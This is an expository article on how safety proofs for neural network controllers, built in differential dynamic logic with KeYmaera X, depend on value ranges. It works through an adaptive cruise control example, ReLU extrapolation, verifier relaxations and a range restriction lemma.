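# Value ranges in safety proofs for neural network controllers

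## Neural controllers and what it means to prove them safe

A neural network controller is a neural network whose outputs steer a physical system, for example by setting the acceleration of a car or the climb rate of an aircraft. Engineers train such controllers to pursue goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as passenger comfort or low energy use. A safety proof is a mathematical argument that the controlled system never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision with the car in front. Such proofs often cover only cases where the measured quantities and the commands stay within stated intervals, called value ranges.

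A single failed test shows that a system is unsafe, but no number of passed tests can prove it safe. Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many situations untried, because the state of a physical system varies over a continuum.

### The network and the loop around it

Seen from outside, a feed-forward neural network is a function g that turns a list of real numbers into another list of real numbers. A cruise controller might take two inputs, the gap to the car ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing, and return one output, an acceleration. Inside, the network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the vector x from the previous layer by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f, the activation function:

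```
next layer = f(W·x + b)
```

Training sets the numbers in W and b, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Verification tools most often handle networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation function. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

The input space of a ReLU network divides into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every unit stays either on (z positive) or off, so g is a matrix times the input plus a constant. Many verification tools rely on this structure. The function also has a value at every point of its input space, including gaps and speeds that never occurred in training.

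The network is part of a loop. Sensors measure the state, the network computes a command, and the physical system moves under that command until the next decision. Whether a command is safe depends on what follows it. A car that accelerates 20 metres behind another does not hit it immediately. The crash comes later, after a period when even full braking could not have prevented it. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch therefore treats safety as a property of the network together with its environment.

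### Verification with and without the physics

Open-loop verification checks a network without modelling its environment. A tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. These tools can handle fairly large networks. If one proves that a network always brakes when the gap is under ten metres, a proof that the network prevents collisions still has to show that braking at ten metres is early enough.

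Closed-loop verification uses a plant model, a mathematical description of the physical system that the controller acts on. The tool starts from a set of initial states and computes a set containing every state the system can reach after one control period, then after two, and so on, checking that none of these sets contains a forbidden state. The exact sets usually can't be computed, so the tool encloses them in larger sets with simpler shapes. The excess can grow with each step until the enclosure contains forbidden states that the real system would never enter, which makes the check inconclusive. The proof covers a limited time, which could in principle be arbitrarily long but according to Mitsch is seconds at most in practice, and this is of little use for a flight of several hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) raise the same objection for cars in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers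 via Differential Dynamic Logic*, arguing that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip.

A proof by loop invariant removes the time limit. A loop invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the control loop preserves. By induction, it holds after any number of passes, so if it also rules out the forbidden states, the system is safe after every pass. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, use this induction to extend computations over a single control period to all time. They look for a set of states from which the system returns to the set after one period, stays safe throughout that period, and receives only commands that its actuators can carry out.

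The hard part is finding the invariant and proving that the loop preserves it. Some researchers train a second function, called a barrier certificate, whose values separate the states the system can reach from the forbidden ones, and then try to verify that function. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, for continuous-time systems, researchers had verified such certificates only for simple linear controllers. They instead take the invariant from an existing proof in a logic built for this kind of system.

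### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is used for proving statements about programs that mix discrete control steps with differential equations. Platzer developed it, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X implements it. Programs in dL are built from a few constructs.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | gives x the value of the expression e |
| `x := *` | gives x an arbitrary real value |
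| `?Q` | continues if Q is true in the current state, and otherwise discards the run |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q, the domain, stays true |
| `α; β` | runs α and then β |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α*` | runs α any number of times, including none |

Several of these constructs deliberately leave the outcome open. The choice `α ∪ β` has no rule for choosing, so a proof has to cover both branches. A differential equation may stop at any moment inside its domain, so a property that holds after every run also holds at every instant between the controller's actions.

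In dL, the box formula `[α]φ` is true in a state if φ holds after every run of the program α from that state. The formula `⟨α⟩φ` is true if φ holds after at least one run. Proofs break programs into smaller parts by replacing `[α; β]φ` with the equivalent `[α][β]φ`, and `[α ∪ β]φ` with the equivalent `[α]φ ∧ [β]φ`. Once the proof rules have also dealt with the loops and differential equations, only arithmetic over the real numbers remains, which a decision procedure can settle.

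In Platzer's description, a run that fails a test `?Q` is "cut off, and not considered any further". `[?Q]φ` therefore means the same as Q → φ. Where Q is false, no runs remain, so `[?Q]φ` is true regardless of φ. Tests are harmless in ordinary programs such as "if Q then α else β", written `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`, because one of the two tests always passes. A test with no branch for the opposite case is an assumption, and the proof does not cover the runs it discards.

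### Control envelope, contract and controller monitor

The model contains a control envelope, which describes all the control actions that the designers permit, and have proved safe, in each state. The envelope replaces the network because, as Mitsch notes, writing the network itself into such a program, as the assignment `u := nn(x)` followed by the differential equation, typically makes safety analysis over unlimited time infeasible.

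Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a deliberately crude car. It sits at a position x on a line, its controller sets the velocity v directly, and x must stay positive. The controller acts at least every T seconds. In dL the envelope and the plant model are:

```
ctrl   ≡  v := *; ?(x + T·v > 0)
plant  ≡  t := 0; {x' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
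```

The envelope permits any velocity that would keep the car on the positive side for the next T seconds. Its test is also an assumption, but it concerns the controller's own behaviour, so an engineer can enforce or verify it. In the plant model, a clock t starts at zero, and the domain t ≤ T forces a new decision within T seconds. The controller may decide earlier, so the proof also covers a controller that runs at irregular intervals.

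A contract is a formula saying that from given starting states the control loop always keeps a given safety condition. For the crude car:

```
T > 0 ∧ x > 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] x > 0
```

The loop invariant is x > 0 and T > 0. After s seconds at a velocity v that passes the test, with s no greater than T, the car is at x + s·v. If v is positive or zero, this is at least x. If v is negative, it is at least x + T·v, which the test guarantees to be positive. One pass through the loop therefore preserves x > 0, and so does any number of passes.

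A controller monitor links an actual controller to the safety proof for the control envelope. It is a formula for checking whether the envelope permits a proposed action in a given state, and it relates old values to new ones, with a plus sign marking the new. A method called ModelPlex derives the monitor from the envelope. For the crude car, the result is in essence x⁺ = x ∧ x + T·v⁺ > 0, which means that the controller leaves the position unchanged and sets a velocity that satisfies the inequality. According to Teuber and colleagues, a monitor is correct if, whenever it is true of a pair of old and new values, the envelope has at least one run that leads from the old values to the new. The safety proof for the envelope then covers that action, regardless of what computed it.

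A monitor contains neither programs nor quantifiers, so a computer can evaluate it cheaply while the system runs. It can also serve before deployment. For a network with input x and output v⁺, one verifies that

```
x > 0  →  x + T·v⁺ > 0
```

holds for every input. On the left is the loop invariant, on the right the monitor. States outside the invariant do not matter, since the loop never reaches them. This is an open-loop question about the network alone, yet together with the contract a positive answer gives safety for unlimited time. The physics sits in the contract, which somebody has to prove only once and can use again after each retraining.

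Many contracts of this kind already exist for controllers without neural networks. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page on verified cruise control, describes a formal proof that cars do not collide, however many are on the street and even when new ones join from on-ramps.

### Adaptive cruise control

Teuber and colleagues use a smaller version of the cruise control problem as their running example. A car follows another that drives at constant speed in a single lane. They describe it by relative position and relative velocity, with signs that differ between their main text and their appendix. The ambiguity disappears if one writes p for the gap and c for the closing speed, which is positive when the gap is shrinking:

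```
p' = −c,   c' = a,   −B ≤ a ≤ A
```

A negative a is braking, and −B is the hardest braking available. The controller decides at least every T seconds, and the safety condition is p > 0. Teuber and colleagues set A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. These constants are illustrative. In metres and seconds, a braking rate of 100 is about ten times the acceleration of free fall, far more than any road car can achieve. The dynamics are also simpler than those of the benchmark version in JuliaReach's documentation for a closed-loop verification tool. *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* describes that version with six variables, the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The acceleration follows the command with a lag, and a small term in the square of the speed slows the car.

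When is the situation still under control? Under full braking the closing speed falls to zero after c/B seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by c²/(2B). The car needs more room than that, so p > c²/(2B), or

```
p > 0  ∧  2Bp > c²
```

This is the loop invariant, and full braking preserves it. Let D = 2Bp − c². When a = −B, the rate of change of D is 2B·(−c) − 2c·(−B) = 0, so D stays constant. If D starts positive, it stays positive, and since 2Bp = D + c², so does the gap p. For example, if B = 100, p = 20 and c = 60, then D = 4,000 − 3,600 = 400, and when the closing speed reaches zero the gap is 400/200 = 2.

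Teuber and colleagues print the second half of the invariant with ≥ in place of >. The two versions differ only at the boundary, where the printed one fails. With p = 18 and c = 60, both sides equal 3,600, and full braking brings the closing speed to zero exactly as the gap reaches zero, which violates p > 0. The argument holds with the strict inequality.

A controller that always brakes fully would be safe and useless. The envelope therefore has two more branches:

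```
ctrl   ≡  a := −B
          ∪ (a := 0; ?E₀)
          ∪ (a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ E₁))
plant  ≡  t := 0; {p' = −c, c' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}

p > 0 ∧ 2Bp > c²  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0
```

The conditions E₀ and E₁ have to guarantee that D is still positive whenever the next decision comes. For a general acceleration a, the rate of change of D is −2(B + a)c. The factor B + a is never negative, so D falls (or stands still) while the gap is closing and rises (or stands still) while it is opening. With a = 0 the closing speed is constant and D moves in one direction only. It is then enough to look at the end of the period, where the gap is p − cT:

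```
E₀  ≡  2B(p − cT) > c²
```

For any other a, the gap after T seconds is p − cT − aT²/2 and the closing speed is c + aT. The corresponding condition on the end of the period is 2B(p − cT − aT²/2) > (c + aT)². In one case this is too weak. If the car brakes so that c passes from positive to negative within the period, the gap is smallest somewhere in the middle. Suppose p = 0.01, c = 1 and a = −20. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.01 again and D is back at its old value, but halfway through, the gap was −0.015. The second part of the condition excludes this:

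```
E₁  ≡  2B(p − cT − aT²/2) > (c + aT)²
       ∧ (c + aT > 0  ∨  c < 0  ∨  c² < −2ap)
```

The first two alternatives in the last line describe periods without such a turning point. The third applies when there is one, and it holds exactly when some gap is left at that point.

The controller monitor follows the same pattern. Given p and c, it accepts a new acceleration a⁺ if a⁺ = −B, or if a⁺ = 0 and E₀ holds, or if a⁺ lies between −B and A and satisfies E₁. At p = 20 and c = 60, the monitor rejects coasting because 2B(p − cT) is 2,800, which is less than the c² of 3,600. It accepts any braking harder than about 64.8. If the network outputs −70 in this state, the monitor accepts it. It rejects −60, even though no collision would follow within the next tenth of a second, because the car would leave the invariant and no later braking could prevent a collision.

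### Unbounded in time and unbounded in values

The cruise control contract's guarantee is unbounded in both time and values, because the loop may run any number of times and the variables p and c are real numbers with no upper limit. For the envelope, proving this unbounded guarantee takes no extra work, since the algebra above works for large numbers as well as small ones.

Requiring a network to be safe for unbounded values is a severe demand. A gap of 1,000,000 with a closing speed of 14,142 barely satisfies the invariant, because 2Bp is 200,000,000 and c² is 199,996,164. In this state the monitor accepts only braking harder than about 98.6. A proof over all real values would therefore require the network to brake almost as hard as it can at a distance of a thousand kilometres, with a closing speed that no car has ever reached. Nobody trains a cruise controller on such data, and no driver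 would notice a wrong output there, but it would still be a counterexample and the proof would fail.

A safety proof can be limited in time but cover a broad range of values, or the reverse. A closed-loop tool might cover a wide set of starting states for half a second, while another proof can cover trips of any length as long as the gap and the closing speed stay within fixed intervals. Teuber and colleagues take the second approach. They hold that networks trained on a particular range of values can be proved safe only if the proof uses that range, and they include it by adding a test, called a range check, to the plant model. The proof still covers unlimited time, but only for values within the range.

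## Why proofs are stated for intervals, and where the intervals come from

A proof over all real inputs usually fails, even when the network works well in ordinary use. Training determines the network's behaviour only near the training data, and many real-valued inputs describe states that no physical system can reach. Verification tools also need finite input bounds to give precise results.

### Behaviour far from the training data

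A hand-written controller follows instructions that apply to a gap of 5,000 metres as much as to a gap of 50. A trained network learns from examples instead. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group from the aviation, railway and car industries, lists this among the significant differences between learned and conventional software.

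Examples from a bounded range cannot determine how a function behaves outside it. According to *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), for any finite training window and any tolerance, infinitely many processes agree to within that tolerance inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it. For example, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine function stays within 0.007 of it between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

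In a ReLU network, the continuation is eventually a straight line. To see why, start at a point x₀ of the input space and move in a fixed direction d. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A straight path that has left a region therefore never returns to it. Since there are only finitely many regions to pass through, the path ends in one that it never leaves. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this for paths from the origin, and the same argument works from any other starting point. Inside the last region the network is a matrix V times the input plus a vector b, so after a distance s the output is

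```
g(x₀ + s·d)  =  V·x₀ + b + s·(V·d)
```

Only the last term changes with s. Unless V·d is zero, the output grows in proportion to the distance and leaves any bounded actuator range.

On one path for the cruise controller, the closing speed c is zero and the gap p keeps growing. Every state on this path satisfies the loop invariant, so a proof over all real values has to cover the whole path. If the network's last linear piece on the path is 0.02p − 1, it commands a harmless acceleration of 3 at a gap of 200 metres. The command reaches the limit A = 100 at 5,050 metres, and the controller monitor rejects it at any larger gap.

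A designer can prevent this with clipping, which replaces any command outside the actuator range by the nearest end of the range. But a command inside the range can still be unsafe. Write D for 2Bp − c², as before, and follow the curve D = 1 towards ever higher closing speeds. On this part of the curve the monitor's condition is equivalent to

```
(B + a)·T·(2c + aT)  <  D
```

As c grows, only accelerations closer and closer to −B satisfy the condition. The curve is a parabola, which crosses a straight border at most twice, so it too ends in a single region of the network, where the output has the form αp + βc + γ. On the curve, p equals (c² + 1)/(2B), so the output is a polynomial in c, and the only polynomial that approaches −B for large c is the constant −B. Without clipping, the network would therefore have to command exactly full braking throughout an unbounded region. With clipping,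 the unclipped output only has to be at or below −B on the far part of the curve, but there is no reason to expect training on ordinary traffic to produce that either.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of ReLU networks begin to follow a straight line almost at the edge of the training data. They trained the networks by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. They also proved that, for two-layer networks, the slope approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitesimally small training steps, but their experiments showed the same pattern across ordinary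 widths and depths.

So a trained network is more predictable outside its data than the sine example might suggest, but a straight continuation is rarely the right one. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but continued linear functions well if the training data surrounded the origin in every direction. When some coordinates took only negative values in training, the error was much larger even for linear functions. Raw cruise control data do not surround the origin, because a gap is never negative, but shifting the inputs so that zero lies in the middle of the data can fix this.

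In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the function x² with a network of twelve ReLU units and raised the number of evenly spaced training points from 5 to 150. The number of kinks the network used rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the kinks. Where there are no data, nothing in training requires a kink, and the function continues in a straight line.

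*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks with tanh or sigmoid units approach constant outputs exponentially fast as inputs move away from the data. Their output is therefore bounded, but the constant is not guaranteed to be a safe command. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

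A classifier's output can be highly confident even when the input is unfamiliar. A ReLU classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved that far out along almost any ray, the differences between the scores grow in proportion to the distance, so the probability of one class tends to 1. They tested this by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three other image collections. They also point out that confidence can become arbitrarily high only if the inputs are unbounded.

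### Values that cannot occur

A proof over all real values fails if the network gives even one wrong command in a state no real car can reach, such as the thousand-kilometre gap in the earlier example. If the verifier stops at that counterexample, the engineer still does not know whether the network also fails at a realistic gap, such as thirty metres.

Teuber and colleagues therefore allow intervals based on what the implementation can physically do, such as the car's possible relative velocities. These limits apply to the true state, but the network receives sensor readings, which can be wrong. A faulty radar can show a gap of 5,000 metres when the true gap is 50, so justifying an interval for a network input requires an argument about the sensor as well as the car.

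### Finite bounds for the verifier

Even for a well-behaved network on physically possible inputs, a verifier works much better with finite intervals. Many tools replace each ReLU unit with a simpler shape that encloses it. Let z be the weighted sum that enters the unit, y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Three linear inequalities then hold for every value that the unit can produce:

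```
y ≥ 0,    y ≥ z,    y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this enclosure, now often called the triangle relaxation. Its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A linear programming solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can handle the triangle efficiently, but the triangle also contains pairs of z and y that the real unit never produces.

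The error is the height of the upper line above the ReLU function. For negative z it is u(z − l)/(u − l), which rises as z approaches zero. For positive z it is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which falls as z grows. The error is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l).

| Interval for z | Largest error | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [−10, 10] | 5 | 50 |
| [−1, 100] | 0.99 | 50 |
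| [−100, 100] | 50 | 5,000 |
| no bounds | unlimited | unlimited |

The interval [−1, 100] keeps the error small because the error can never exceed the distance from zero to the nearer end. One missing bound is therefore tolerable. If u goes to infinity while l stays at −1, the upper line becomes y ≤ z + 1. If both bounds are missing, there is no upper line, and the solver can make the output arbitrarily large.

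The bounds l and u come from the input intervals. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the simplest method, interval arithmetic, which works through the network layer by layer. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the smallest value it does the reverse. Because it treats the inputs of each layer as independent, its bounds are often too wide.

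A small network shows the effect. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let two units compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Each lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2. But the sum is |x|, which never exceeds 1, because at most one of the units is nonzero at a time. Now let a unit in the next layer receive h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. Its input is always negative, so it always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic bounds the input only to [−1.5, 0.5]. The triangle for this unit therefore has an error of up to 0.375, whereas an exact treatment would have none.

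The triangle relaxation can tighten such bounds because it keeps track of the shared input. Here the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, the true maximum. Ehlers uses this by having the solver compute the smallest and largest possible value of every unit, building new triangles from these values, and repeating the process if necessary. But the upper lines exist only because x already has finite bounds.

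Current tools still use the same construction. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same upper line from (l, 0) to (u, u). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into smaller ones. Splitting the interval [−100, 100] at zero removes the error for that unit, because the ReLU function is a straight line on each half. But the number of cases can double with every split, and a wider input box leaves more units that need splitting.

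In principle, a tool could do without bounds. Once it has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is affine and the remaining question is a linear program, whose region may be unbounded. Teuber and colleagues accordingly list the safety question for ReLU networks as decidable, with no condition on the size of the inputs. Searching every on-off combination would settle the question, but a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Finite intervals let the tool rule out most of these without checking each one. The linear approximations that replace polynomial conditions such as 2Bp > c² also rely on finite intervals.

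### Choosing the intervals

The simplest source of intervals is the training set. For each variable, an engineer records the smallest and largest values. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) calls the result a tight box. For n variables, the box consists of 2n numbers, which a program can compute in one pass through the data. Adding data can enlarge the box but never shrink it, so the method is sensitive to outliers. A single faulty record with a gap of 5,000 metres extends the box to 5,000 metres.

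A tight box is also slightly too small for practical use, since new measurements will sometimes fall just outside it. Engineers usually add a margin on each side. The margin contains no data, but a proof does not depend on data, so the verifier can still check whether the network behaves safely there. An engineer can also widen the box step by step until verification fails, which gives the largest range that the proof supports. That range may be wider or narrower than the range of the data.

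Physical and sensor limits provide other bounds. A radar might have a stated maximum range, and the brakes and engine limit the acceleration to between −B and A. For images, the data format sets the bounds. Ehlers notes that the inputs of image networks usually lie in [0, 1], and that developers often scale other inputs to [0, 1] or [−1, 1] before training. Scaling alone does not bound the inputs. If a developer maps gaps between 10 and 200 metres linearly to [−1, 1], the same formula maps a gap of 400 metres to about 3.1 and does not prevent that value from reaching the network.

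The designers may also specify the conditions in which the system has to work, such as a range of speeds on a certain type of road. The car industry calls this specification the operational design domain. Ideally, the designers would write it first, and the developers would then collect data to cover it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, observe that for complex autonomous systems the specification is often incomplete and exists only implicitly, as the collected data. In that case, an interval taken from the specification actually comes from the data.

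This is awkward for certification because an assessor needs some independent reason to believe that the data cover the intended use. Delseny and colleagues list seven main challenges for certifying learned components, including the difficulty of specifying them and the quality and representativeness of data. Their white paper discusses the problem alongside established standards, including DO-178C for aviation software and ISO 26262 for cars, but it comes from industry and research and has no regulatory force.

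When the sources disagree, it matters which one gives the wider range. Suppose the specification includes gaps of up to 250 metres but the training data end at 200. The developers can collect more data, narrow the specification, or keep 250 as the bound and see whether the proof succeeds. If they instead set the bound at 200 because the proof succeeds there, the proof no longer covers part of the intended use. Whichever bounds they choose, the result is a formula stating that every listed variable lies between its lower and upper bound. Teuber and colleagues call it the range formula R.

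### Corners without data

A box treats each variable separately, whereas real data usually contain relations between variables. Drivers who approach another car slow down, so high closing speeds tend to occur at large gaps. Suppose a training set consists of five states, with the gap in metres and the closing speed in metres per second:

```
(10, 2)   (40, 0)   (60, 20)   (150, 15)   (200, 40)
```

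The tight box covers gaps from 10 to 200 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second. It includes the corner (10, 40), where the car is ten metres behind another and closing at 144 kilometres per hour. Both values occur in the data, but no training state is anywhere near the combination.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a point that looks normal in each coordinate but lies well outside an elliptical cloud of data. As a remedy, they describe the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. In the example, the corner's gap is 1.0 standard deviations below the mean and its closing speed is 1.5 above, so neither is unusual. But its Mahalanobis distance is 4.7, while none of the five training states exceeds 1.6.

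The discrepancy grows with the number of variables. If the data fill a ball that just fits into the box, they occupy 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, where most of the box consists of combinations of values that never occurred in the data.

These corners make a safety proof harder but don't invalidate it, because the proof covers every point in the box, whether or not it resembles the data. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the corner (10, 40) satisfies the loop invariant, and the monitor accepts only braking harder than about 46.9. Verification fails if the network brakes more gently than that. If the network passes, its commands at that corner are safe, but they may still be uncomfortable or wasteful because it was never trained for such a state.

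Verifiers accept linear constraints that link several inputs, so the inequality c ≤ 0.2p + 10 can exclude the corner while keeping all five training states. But if another car cuts in just ahead, the gap drops at once and the closing speed may be high. States like this are rare in training data because they are emergencies, so a proof that follows the shape of the data closely can leave out the cases that matter most. Excluding the corner makes sense if it is physically impossible. If it is merely rare, it is better to retrain the network until the proof succeeds.

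### Several boxes, and boxes with a resolution

Data often form separate groups with empty space between them. Wu and colleagues use k-means to divide the data into clusters of nearby points, then draw a tight box around each cluster. Their example has five points with two coordinates each. Three have a small first coordinate, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and the other two are (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2).

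A single box around all five points is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. If the first three points form one cluster and the last two another, the clusters' boxes are [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. The corner (1.0, 1.0) lies in the large box but in neither of the small ones.

To measure how much empty space the clusters remove, the researchers divide each side of the large box into as many equal parts as there are data points, here five, which produces a grid of 25 cells. Then they count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. One box touches four cells and the other three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. This overestimates the area the small boxes fill, which is 12.5% of the large box, because a cell counts in full even if a box touches only part of it.

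The cells are easy to count exactly in two dimensions, but with 1,000 data points and 20 variables the grid would have 10⁶⁰ cells, too many to count. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the number of cells in each box from its bounds and add the results, which gives an upper estimate. Subtracting the cells in the overlaps between pairs of boxes from this total gives a lower estimate.

A verifier can check each small box separately, and smaller boxes also make for smaller triangles. But a car that moves from one cluster of states to another has to pass through the space between them. If that space lies outside every box, the guarantee doesn't hold there, even though both ends are well inside the data. For a controller, one larger box that the network can satisfy throughout is therefore often more useful than several tight ones.

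### Boxes over hidden-layer values

For images, a box over the inputs is almost useless as a description of the data. Nearly every pixel takes nearly every brightness somewhere in a varied collection of photographs, so the tight box is close to the set of all possible images, including random noise. Hein and colleagues gave noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. The network's average confidence on the noise was 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, and the networks assigned a digit label with a probability of at least 0.95 to about 4,000 of them.

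Researchers therefore often draw the box around values inside the network. In the method of Wu and colleagues, a developer chooses a layer, usually one close to the output, and runs every training image through the network. Each image yields a vector with one number for each unit of that layer. The developer groups the vectors by the class the network assigned and by whether the decision was correct, divides each group into clusters, and draws a tight box around each cluster. The boxes around incorrect decisions show where the network tends to make mistakes. If they overlap with the boxes around correct decisions, the developer can try smaller clusters. If the overlap persists, the layer does not separate correct decisions from incorrect ones well.

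A coarser alternative records only whether each unit is on or off. Cheng and colleagues describe how a developer can store the on-off pattern of every training image, then treat any other pattern as unfamiliar or accept those that differ from a stored pattern in only a few units. An extension uses two bits per unit to distinguish four intervals of its value. Patterns can exclude combinations that a single box would include, because the developer stores the combinations themselves rather than only each unit's extremes.

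A proof can also cover a box over the hidden values at a chosen layer. The later layers form a smaller network that takes these values as inputs, so a verifier can check whether any point in the box leads to a forbidden output. The result applies to every image whose hidden values fall inside the box. The earlier layers determine those values for each image, and the system can check them against the bounds during operation.

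## Adding a range check to the plant model

The safety proof has to account for the intervals the engineer chooses. Teuber and colleagues add a single test to the plant model and show that the existing proof still applies, so engineers do not have to prove the contract again for every new set of intervals.

### The restricted contract

Let lo(v) and hi(v) be the lower and upper bounds for a variable v. The range formula joins the bounds of all listed variables:

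```
R  ≡  lo(v₁) ≤ v₁ ≤ hi(v₁)  ∧  …  ∧  lo(vₙ) ≤ vₙ ≤ hi(vₙ)
```

For the cruise controller, with gap p, closing speed c and acceleration a, Teuber and colleagues use the ranges

```
R  ≡  0 ≤ p ≤ 100  ∧  −200 ≤ c ≤ 200  ∧  −100 ≤ a ≤ 100
```

Write φ for the condition on the starting states and ψ for the safety condition. The original contract and the restricted one are then:

```
original:    φ      →  [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ
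restricted:  φ ∧ R  →  [(ctrl; (plant; ?(R)))*] ψ
```

The restricted contract differs in two places. It adds R to the condition on the starting states, and it puts the range check ?(R) at the end of every pass, after the physical motion. The check discards the run if any listed value is out of bounds at that moment. Since the loop may stop after any number of passes, the contract still covers the first ninety-nine passes of a run that leaves the range in its hundredth.

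In their range restriction lemma (Lemma 20 in the appendix), Teuber and colleagues show that if the original contract is valid, meaning true in every state, then so is the restricted one. They also show that R is an invariant of the restricted loop. The original contract therefore needs to be proved only once, whatever intervals are chosen.

### The proof by invariant

The proof that Teuber and colleagues give starts from a loop invariant I for the original contract. Such an invariant has three properties:

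```
φ → I
I → [ctrl; plant] I
I → ψ
```

The same I also works for the restricted loop. It holds at the start, because φ ∧ R implies φ and φ implies I. It still implies ψ, since neither formula has changed. What remains is to show that a pass with the range check preserves it:

```
I → [ctrl; plant; ?(R)] I
```

The rule for sequences splits off the last step, which turns the right-hand side into `[ctrl; plant][?(R)] I`. A box around a test is an implication, so this is the same as

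```
I → [ctrl; plant] (R → I)
```

This formula is weaker than the original proof's result that I is true after every pass, because I implies R → I. It follows from that result by the monotonicity rule of dL, under which `[α]A` implies `[α]B` if A implies B. So I is a loop invariant of the restricted contract, and the restricted contract is valid.

The proof assumes that an invariant exists, but the lemma assumes only that the original contract is valid. If the contract is valid, the formula `[(ctrl; plant)*]ψ` is always an invariant. It follows from φ by the contract, and it implies ψ because the loop may run zero times. One pass preserves it because a pass followed by any number of further passes is also a run of the loop. The formula isn't useful for checking a network, since it contains a program, but the proof only needs an invariant to exist.

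### The proof by counting runs

The lemma also has a shorter proof that needs no invariant. It treats a program as a set of pairs, each consisting of a state in which a run can start and a state in which that run can end. In this reading, the test ?(R) is the set of pairs (s, s) for which R is true in s. Running the plant and then the test therefore leaves exactly those pairs of the plant whose end state satisfies R:

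```
plant; ?(R)            ⊆   plant
ctrl; (plant; ?(R))    ⊆   ctrl; plant
(ctrl; (plant; ?(R)))* ⊆   (ctrl; plant)*
```

The second line follows from the first because putting the same program in front of both sides cannot add a pair to the left that is missing from the right. The third line follows by applying the second once for each pass.

When φ ∧ R is true in the starting state, so is φ. The original contract therefore guarantees that ψ is true in every state where the original loop can end. The restricted loop can end only in those states, so ψ is true wherever it ends.

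Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, develop a logic in which this argument is a formal proof step. The logic extends dL with formulas α ≤ β, which are true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. The program α then refines β, and every safety property of β carries over to α. The third line above becomes the formula `(ctrl; (plant; ?(R)))* ≤ (ctrl; plant)*`. Prebet and Platzer added the core of the logic to the theorem prover KeYmaera X with about 300 lines of code, so it can check such steps.

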